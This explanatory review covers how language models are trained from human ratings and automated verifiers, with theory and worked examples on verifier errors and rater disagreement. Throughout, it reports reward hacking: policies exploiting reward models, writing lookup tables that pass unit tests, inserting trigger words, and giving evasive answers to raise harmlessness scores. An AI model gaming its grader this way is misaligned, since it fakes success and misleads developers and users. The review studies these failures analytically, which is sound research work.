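# What limits the performance of language models trained with human feedback and automated verifiers

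## How language models are trained from ratings and automated checks

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

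Two kinds of grader score a model's responses during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a verifier, a procedure that judges whether a response is correct, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. Both methods improve models a great deal but leave some error. This error may remain because the graders are inaccurate, in which case better ones should help. It may also remain because people disagree about what a good answer is, in which case even a perfectly accurate grader would not remove all of it.

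### Learning from human ratings

RLHF begins with people comparing responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early system at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They dropped comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. A similar number came from a separate task, in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse of the two.

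A comparison shows which response won, but the training algorithm needs a number for any response the policy might write. The reward model supplies it. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and fit it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

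In the reward model, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. During fitting, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability is 73% and 1.31 if it is 27%. Reducing the total penalty raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

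The last step trains the policy to earn high scores while staying close to the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The exact optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

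The penalty matters because the reward model's scores may be inaccurate for responses unlike those it was trained on. How much the penalty restrains a policy varies. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point. They suspected that they could have done without it.

### Learning from automated checks

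Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as learning from human ratings, but an automated check determines the reward. Lambert gives the example of a model asked to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a short script extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones.

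A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of responses and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

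If one response in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. The figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

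With pass-or-fail rewards, a response's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on the fraction of correct responses in its group, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls q. A correct response has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), which is larger when correct responses are rarer. One correct response among sixteen would have an advantage of about 3.9. If all the responses are correct, or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

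In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs. They did use reward models for general requests, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, to limit this exploitation.

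Most developers now combine the two methods. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes recipes in which developers train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then use them as teachers for one final model. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The final model learns behavior that many different graders rewarded, including what they rewarded by mistake.

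### Where the remaining error comes from

Residual error is the gap between the trained policy and the best policy by the standard that the developers really intended. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, express much the same idea as a difference in utility: the true value of the response that training selects, set against the true value of the best response available. Five things can open the gap:

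- The policy may have reached its own limits. It lacks the ability, the data or the training time to write a better response, though the grader would have rewarded one.
- The grader may be wrong, accepting a bad response or rejecting a good one.
- Raters may be inconsistent, so that one person answers the same question differently on different occasions and the labels carry that noise into the reward model.
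- Raters may disagree, with stable differences between people over which response is better.
- The policy may exploit the grader, earning high scores in ways that do not serve the purpose of the score. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Exploitation requires a flawed grader, but it does more damage than the grader's average accuracy would suggest. Liu and colleagues explain that because training favors high-scoring responses, it concentrates the policy on those that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the original comparisons. A reward model can therefore predict held-out human labels well and still be a poor training target. Simulations have traced the point at which further gains in score stop helping.

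Inconsistency and disagreement among raters are hard to tell apart because the Bradley-Terry formula treats them alike. Suppose 70% of the labels favour response A over response B. It may be that every rater prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time, or that 70% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. The fitted score difference is 0.85 in both cases. Yet a policy that always gives A satisfies everyone in the first case and only 70% of people in the second, and collecting more labels would not change this. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases. If the mistakes are independent, inconsistent raters would repeat their answer only 58% of the time, while divided raters would always repeat theirs.

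How much each source contributes depends on the task. In the prime-number problem, nobody disputes that the answer is 77. If the policy never produces that answer, every response in the group scores zero and training stalls, which is a limit of the policy. If the policy writes the right number but omits the box, the script may reject a correct response. Because the script does not check the working, a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound calculation.

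A programming task with few tests leaves more room for grading errors. Lambert's example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that only looked up those three values would pass. If one response in the group of four above did this, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the fake solution would get the same advantage as the real one, 1.0. A single case like this is a grader error, and it may not harm the final policy, since verifier errors are provably harmless under some conditions. If the policy learns to write lookup tables because they are rewarded, it is exploiting the grader. More tests would catch the lookup table but would not settle every question about quality. Lambert's sample solution passes all three tests, but it is recursive and would need about 40 billion calls to compute the 50th number. Whether that makes it wrong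 depends on what the user needs the function for.

Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a secure job and start a business. One rater wants a clear recommendation, another wants the risks set out and the decision left open, and they may still disagree after long reflection. Until somebody decides whose judgement counts, there is no best response, so residual error is undefined. The other sources of error remain. A rater may be tired, the reward model may favour length over substance, and the policy may lack knowledge of small businesses. Policies can also exploit the reward model here. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They attributed this to training too hard on the harmlessness score, which a model could raise by being evasive.

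### Two hypotheses and their remedies

One hypothesis is that inaccurate graders cause most of the remaining error. It holds that there is usually a better response that well-informed people would recognize, but the policy misses it because the tests are incomplete, the reward model is weak or the raters are careless. DeepSeek's results in mathematics fit this hypothesis, since progress was fast where checking was nearly exact. So does Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones. The hypothesis also explains some apparent disagreement between raters. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Two people who disagree about such a response may have the same values and differ only because one of them has not clicked the link. If the hypothesis is right, a more accurate grader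 should produce a better policy, and the remaining error should shrink as graders improve with scale.

The rival hypothesis is that stable differences between people limit how far the gap can narrow. Even if a reward model predicted every rater's labels perfectly, a policy trained to give everybody the same kind of answer would still leave some people with a response they liked less. The researchers and crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' project agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, though that figure reflects inconsistency as well as disagreement. Liu and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, whose creators recorded who gave each rating so that others could study the differences instead of averaging them. If this hypothesis is right, better graders will bring diminishing gains on contested requests, and the gap will narrow only when developers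 change the training target, for instance by letting the model answer different people differently.

Grader error and disagreement among raters can limit performance in different domains, and neither explains the failures of a policy that cannot do the task. They also need different remedies. Developers can reduce grader error by adding tests, using larger reward models, finding better-informed raters or averaging several reward models. To address disagreement, they have to decide whose preferences count. Liu and colleagues list the main options: the average preference, that of a subgroup, that of each individual, or a compromise that holds up across groups. More labels make the estimate of any one of these more precise, but they don't determine which one to use. A developer who mistakes disagreement for grader error will pay for increasingly precise estimates of one group's average preference.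 The opposite mistake is to treat a false statement as a matter of opinion.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can remove disagreement from the data even though users still disagree. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has low noise and high bias. An AI judge may therefore remove much of the inconsistency in the ratings, but it also replaces the varied tastes of many people with one fairly steady taste.

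Many tasks fall between the two hypotheses, especially those that developers grade by rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that an AI judge applies. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its hard rules include exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, and "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Other criteria call for engaging language and no unnecessary detail, which can conflict. A more accurate judge would count the artefacts without fail and might predict well which descriptions most visitors find intriguing, but the rubric's writer has already decided for every reader how much intrigue should weigh against brevity.

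## Theory: what verifier errors do to the trained model

A verifier can accept a wrong response or reject a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such mistakes only slow reinforcement learning down or also change where it ends. In their model the answer depends on one number, an index that William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. With FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, it is:

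J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J equals the chance that a correct response passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that is more likely to pass a wrong response than a correct one has a negative J.

### An equation for the probability of a wrong answer

The theoretical model treats one question at a time and, in its simplest form, sorts the policy's answers into correct and wrong. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. Training changes p indirectly by changing a number z, which can take any value and determines p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

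Each sampled response moves z by η × advantage × slope, where η is the learning rate and the slope is the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to z. The slope is 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a correct one. Wrong responses occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so z moves on average by −η × p(1 − p) × gap, where the gap is the mean advantage of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the average change in p per step is −η × p²(1 − p)² × gap.

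The verifier's errors enter through the gap. A correct response passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so their average rewards differ by exactly J. GRPO, the training algorithm in the model, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Overall a share q = 1 − FNR − Jp of responses passes, and for pass-or-fail rewards σ is √(q(1 − q)). The gap is J/σ, which gives:

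dp/dt = −η × J/σ(p) × p²(1 − p)²

Here t counts training steps. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, because a pass carries no information about correctness. If J is below zero, p rises towards one and the policy loses whatever ability it had.

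When J is positive, the verifier's errors change how fast p falls, but p still falls to zero, so extra training can make up for a poor verifier. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". Their rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

The equation also extends to many distinct answers. The direction of change still depends only on J, but the speed is multiplied by a factor that measures how concentrated the policy is on a few answers. The correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct answers. The remaining probability on wrong answers spreads evenly among them.

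### A test on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the tests' verdicts as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

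| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The model's performance barely changed there, but at J = −0.1 the model lost nearly all of it. Response length may have contributed to this collapse, because the training software gave zero reward to any response it cut off. If failing models write longer responses, this rule adds false negatives and lowers J further.

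The experiment is much weaker evidence that noisy and clean runs end at the same point. After two passes through the data, the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and the researchers drew no conclusion about where the curves would end. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, from another group, found that the gap persisted as compute grew.

### Why false negatives slow the end of training

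The equation simplifies when p is small. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, σ shrinks roughly as √(Jp), and the solution approaches p = 4/(J × T²), where T is the learning rate times the number of steps. If there are false negatives, σ levels off at √(FNR × (1 − FNR)), and the solution approaches p = √(FNR × (1 − FNR))/(J × T), so the error falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/T².

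Suppose the target p is 1%. With a perfect verifier, T must reach √(4/0.01) = 20. With J = 0.7 and no false negatives, T must reach √(4/0.007), or about 24. If J is still 0.7 but the verifier has 10% false negatives and 20% false positives, σ levels off at 0.3 and T must reach 0.3/0.007, or about 43. The differences are larger for a stricter target of p = 0.1%, where the three values are 63, 76 and 429.

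These formulas keep only the largest term. Solving the full equation numerically from a starting p of 50% gives about 20, 24 and 52 for the 1% target, so the formula underestimates the extra training that false negatives require. With either method, dividing by J predicts the extra training poorly, because J is 0.7 in both noisy cases but they need different amounts.

The cause is how GRPO scales rewards. Late in training, nearly every response is correct. With a perfect verifier, the rare wrong response is the only one rejected in its group, so it gets a large negative advantage. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct responses at random, rejections are common, and the wrong response is penalized no more than the correct ones rejected by mistake. At p = 1%, the gap J/σ is 10 with a perfect verifier, 8.4 with false positives alone and 2.3 with the mixture. False positives do little harm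 at this stage because few wrong responses are left to accept.

Early in training, the order is reversed. In the experiment, of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one with only false negatives did better. Rad and colleagues took this as support for their late-time rates, but those rates favour the verifier with only false positives. The full equation explains the result better, because the policy was still wrong on more than 80% of attempts, far from the late stage. At p = 87%, the gap is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. At p = 1%, the figures are 0.66 and 5.5. If the errors are random, the theory favours a strict verifier for hard questions and a lenient one for questions that the policy has nearly mastered.

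### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct the rewards on average. One method, called backward correction, subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a pass becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction also increases the variance of the rewards. With 50% false positives and 40% false negatives, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5 and −5.

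Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) tested this method and a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. If that rate is 0.1, each accepted response gets a weight of 0.1 and each rejected one a weight of −0.9. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. With a false positive rate of 0.2, wrong ones average 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update pushes down wrong responses and leaves correct ones alone, whatever the false positive rate, as long as J is positive.

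Both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward one converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck responses that the rule-based verifier had rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. When Cai and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

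There is a theoretical reason to expect modest gains. GRPO scales rewards within each group, which completely cancels a backward correction applied beforehand. If the correction is applied afterwards, it mostly enlarges the update. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Such a change can restore lost speed, but it does not identify which accepted responses were wrong.

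### Limited training and the KL penalty

The "rate, not fate" result assumes unlimited training. With a fixed budget, a policy that learns more slowly is worse when training stops. Many training runs also include a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that any such penalty, however small, replaces the end points of zero and one with an equilibrium between them that depends on J. The penalty also stops a verifier with negative J from driving the policy to complete failure.

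El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a KL penalty, random errors strictly lower the final success rate, though the policy still improves on its starting point whenever J is positive. In their analysis, each round of training sets the odds of success to the starting odds times e^(J/(βσ)), where β is the strength of the penalty, and the rounds continue until the success rate settles.

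The loss depends heavily on β. For a question that the starting model gets right half the time, and a verifier with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the formula gives a final success rate of about 85% at β = 1, against almost 100% with a perfect verifier. At β = 0.1, the noisy verifier also gives almost 100%. False negatives cause nearly all of the loss at β = 1, because they keep σ from shrinking. With 30% false positives and no false negatives, J is the same, but the success rate approaches 100% even at β = 1. So "rate, not fate" is not exactly true when there is a penalty, but random errors noticeably lower the final success rate only when the penalty is strong.

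The theory also implies that the policy can improve only if it sometimes answers correctly, since the equation gives no change if p starts at exactly one, meaning every answer is wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens solutions the model can already find and does not reliably create new ones. Learning is also very slow when correct answers are rare. With a perfect verifier, its speed is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, so accuracy improves about 127 times more slowly on a question that the policy gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right half the time.

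The equation also describes averages, whereas real training uses small groups of responses. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct response. With a perfect verifier, the other 92% have no effect on the policy. A verifier with 20% false positives would pass some but not all of the responses in 83% of these all-wrong groups, and each such group would push the policy towards an arbitrary wrong answer. The pushes cancel on average, and Rad and colleagues compare the remaining fluctuations to genetic drift in a small population.

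### Sampling until a response passes

False positives do more harm than false negatives if a developer uses the verifier only to filter finished responses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies drawing responses from a model until one passes. With an unlimited budget, some response will eventually pass, so accuracy on a question equals the probability that a passing response is correct. Drawing more responses cannot raise that probability. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and the verifier passes 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. Then 45% of all responses are correct and pass, while 10% are wrong and pass, so accuracy cannot exceed 45/55, or about 82%. False negatives set no such ceiling, because the developer can keep drawing until a correct response passes.

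Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much more extensive tests to determine whether a program was correct. Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For some models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

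More attempts could even make the results worse. When each correct program scored 1 and each accepted wrong program scored −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for the four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even ignoring the computation used. Easy tasks produce a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

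False positives do limited harm when the number of samples is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the average false positive rate. With five samples and a 1% false positive rate, the drop is at most five percentage points.

Training can escape the ceiling on resampling because it repeats the selection. In the example above, a correct response is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Suppose a developer samples responses, retrains the model to imitate only those that pass, and repeats the process. Over three rounds, the odds of a correct response rise from 1 to 4.5, about 20 and about 91, which correspond to accuracies of 82%, 95% and 99%. This works only if the verifier's errors are independent from one check to the next. Errors in unit tests are not, because a wrong program that passes once will pass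 every time the policy writes it.

### Wrong answers that always pass

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the response contains. The false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training if the error is random, but can change if it is systematic, because the policy may learn to write responses that trigger or avoid the error. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

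Rad and colleagues' equation covers only random error. They assume that the wrong answers to a question all pass at one rate and the correct answers all pass at their own rate, a condition they call block symmetry. Without this condition, each answer has its own pass rate, and training favours answers that pass more often than average, whether or not they are correct.

A policy might start with three kinds of answer to a programming question. Half its programs are correct, and the verifier passes these 90% of the time. Another 49% are ordinary wrong programs, which pass 10% of the time. The last 1% are lookup tables of the expected outputs, which always pass. The average false positive rate across both kinds of wrong program is 11.8%, so J is 0.78, better than in most of the noisy runs above.

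The formula for the exact optimal policy multiplies starting probabilities by e^(score/β). When the score is the pass rate, the formula gives the following results as the KL penalty weakens.

| Strength of KL penalty (β) | Responses that pass | Responses that are correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 82% | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 96% | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 25% | −0.10 |
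| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | −0.10 |

At first, optimization mainly removes the ordinary wrong programs, and accuracy rises. The lookup tables also become more common and soon make up most of the remaining wrong answers, so the average false positive rate climbs towards 100%. Accuracy peaks at about 96%, when J reaches zero, and then falls while the pass rate keeps rising. The rule about the sign of J holds throughout, but J changes during training, so its value at the start does not predict the outcome.

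Rarity gives limited protection. If lookup tables make up 1% of the starting responses, they become as common as correct programs at a β of about 0.026. If they start a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, that β falls only to about 0.012. The formula assumes that the policy can find the lookup table, but an answer that never appears in any training group earns no reward.

Correcting for the average error rates would not help here either, because a backward correction subtracts the same amount from every reward and divides by the same positive number, so the lookup table still scores highest. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against an exploitable false positive. They also note that there is no analysis like Rad and colleagues' for exploitable errors, so examples like this one show what can happen but not how often it does.

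The outcome depends on how often the lookup table passes compared with a correct program. If it passed less often, say 80% of the time, it would eventually disappear. If both passed equally often, then under the formula above they would keep their starting ratio of 1 to 50, and accuracy would stop at 98%. In the GRPO equations of Rad and colleagues, the most common of several equally rewarded answers displaces the others, so a policy could settle on the lookup table for any question where the table was the more common answer at the start.

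An exploitable error can also stop further learning without damaging correct behavior. Egashira and colleagues consider a verifier that passes any response containing a certain word. Once the policy always includes the word, every response passes and learning stops. If responses with the word also tend to use a worse method of solving the problem, training reinforces that method too, and accuracy falls.

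Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful. If a verifier accepts fractions but rejects the equivalent decimals, the policy can learn to write fractions, so a high false negative rate at the start need not limit the final result. The exception is a question on which the verifier rejects every correct answer the policy can produce, because the policy then gets no reward for solving it.

With enough training and little or no KL penalty, a verifier therefore puts a ceiling on accuracy for a question when the policy can reach a wrong answer that passes at least as often as every correct answer it can reach. This can't be detected from average error rates, because one such wrong answer is enough. More training does not remove the ceiling and may push the policy further towards the wrong answer. The developer has to change the verifier to reject that answer, for example by adding a test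 that the lookup table fails.

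## Theory: what disagreement between raters does to the trained model

Raters' mistakes and differences in what raters want can produce the same pooled labels, but they affect the trained model differently.

### Mistakes average out, differences do not

Suppose every rater would prefer response A on reflection, and each picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five raters then picks A about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Averaging more labels therefore recovers the shared preference, but it does not remove mistakes that raters have in common. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, liked responses with broken web links.

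Suppose that 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone reports their preference correctly. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated split from about five percentage points to half a point, but it doesn't change the split itself.

Votes also leave out how much the choice matters to each person. Suppose A's supporters get 1 unit of benefit from A and none from B, while B's supporters get 5 units from B and none from A. A policy that always answers A gives users 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units on average, and one that always answers B gives them 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. A wins the vote even though B provides more benefit on average. Giving each user the response they prefer would provide an average of 2.6 units.

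Always answering A therefore loses 2.0 units of benefit per user. Of this, 1.4 units are an aggregation loss, which comes from choosing the wrong single answer. The other 0.6 units are a single-answer loss, which remains even if the policy always answers B, because 60% of users wanted A. Both figures rest on the moral assumption that a unit of benefit counts equally whoever receives it, which labels cannot confirm.

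Some random error in the votes can reduce the aggregation loss, because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their errors reflect how strong their preferences are. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these strengths of preference, A's supporters vote for A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters vote for B 99% of the time. A's share of the pooled vote drops to 44%, and B wins. A wins only if its supporters vote for it more than about 83% of the time.

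When votes contain random error, the option that is worse on average can still win. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% prefer one option by 1 unit and the rest strongly prefer the other. The first option gets at least 51% of the noisy votes, however strong the minority's preference is. If the minority prefers the other option by 10 units, the winning option is worse by 2.3 units on average, and this loss grows without limit as the minority's preference gets stronger.

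### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A reward model without data on users' incomes learns to give this information a low score, which slightly helps most users but badly harms the students who need the grant.

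Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses ranks the responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others. Optimizing a policy against the reward model then pushes the policy towards the response with the highest Borda count.

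The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice when there are more than two responses. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, it would have scored A highest.

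| Comparison | Votes for the first response | Prediction of the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches average benefit if each rater's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Random mistakes can satisfy this condition, but real differences in need often don't, because some responses divide people more than others. For example, most students feel much the same about a reminder of the application deadline, but they differ more about information on the Pell Grant.

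Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that any deterministic method that learns only from comparisons with hidden context will, for some population, rank options wrongly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. However, they do not treat average benefit as the obvious ideal, because Borda counts tend to give less weight to extreme preferences. This harms the low-income students in their example, but it could protect a population from a few people with extreme and dangerous wishes.

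### The error of one reward model on a mixture of groups

Hidden context also limits how well a reward model can predict individual labels. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved a lower bound on this error for raters who come from several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. For a single pair of responses, the average penalty of any pooled model exceeds that of a model that knows each rater's group by at least:

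2 × ρ × K × variance

K is the number of groups, ρ is the smallest group's share, and the variance is taken across the groups' probabilities of preferring the first response. If two groups of equal size prefer the first response with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the bound is 0.32. The actual excess is 0.37. The best pooled prediction is 50%, with a penalty of 0.69, while a model given the group would have a penalty of 0.33.

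In the three-response example, the Bradley-Terry model has an average penalty of 0.56. Of this, 0.45 comes from not knowing each rater's group. A model that reproduced the pooled vote shares exactly would still have this penalty, but one that knew the groups would have none, because the raters are perfectly consistent. The further 0.11 arises because one score per response cannot reproduce all three shares, and a more flexible formula could remove it. A larger reward model with the same inputs would remove neither part.

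The policy depends mainly on which responses score highest, so a high prediction error doesn't necessarily mean the policy will be bad. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) therefore compared a policy trained on pooled labels with one trained for a single group, judging both by that group's own reward. They proved a lower bound on the pooled policy's shortfall. The bound grows with the distinctiveness of the group's preferences and with the share of raters outside the group, and it shrinks with the square of the KL penalty's strength. The shortfall includes the single-answer loss, because no single policy can match the best tailored policy for every group when their preferences conflict.

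Chakraborty and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers in each group, the model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's preferences and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%. Accuracy for the minority fell below the 50% expected from random guessing because the model had learned to give higher scores to responses that the minority disliked.

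### How much average benefit training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the aggregation loss as a ratio called distortion, which is the average benefit of the best single policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. In the 60–40 example with reliable votes, the ratio is 2.0/0.6, or about 3.3. Distortion does not count the single-answer loss, because the best single policy also treats all users alike.

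In their model, every response has a benefit between 0 and 1 for each user. A rater prefers one response to another with a probability equal to the logistic function of s times the difference in benefit, where s measures how reliably raters' choices follow their preferences. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s)

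| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable. A perfectly reliable rater always votes for the better response, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the labels no longer show how strongly raters prefer it.

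The proof constructs a population whose votes don't show which response is best on average. With s = 5, suppose about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority votes for the special response almost every time, but the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits 50–50, however many labels the developer collects. Yet the special response's average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other. With many responses to choose from, a method that has to guess will almost always miss it.

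If each rater makes several comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response by noticing that the same people keep choosing it. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual methods still cannot beat the bound, because they give little or no weight to a response that loses to every other response. With many repeated comparisons from the same rater, a method could work out how much that person benefits from each response, up to a constant.

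Standard RLHF can do worse than the bound. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula above (6.4 when s is 5) if the KL divergence is not limited, but can grow exponentially with s if it is.

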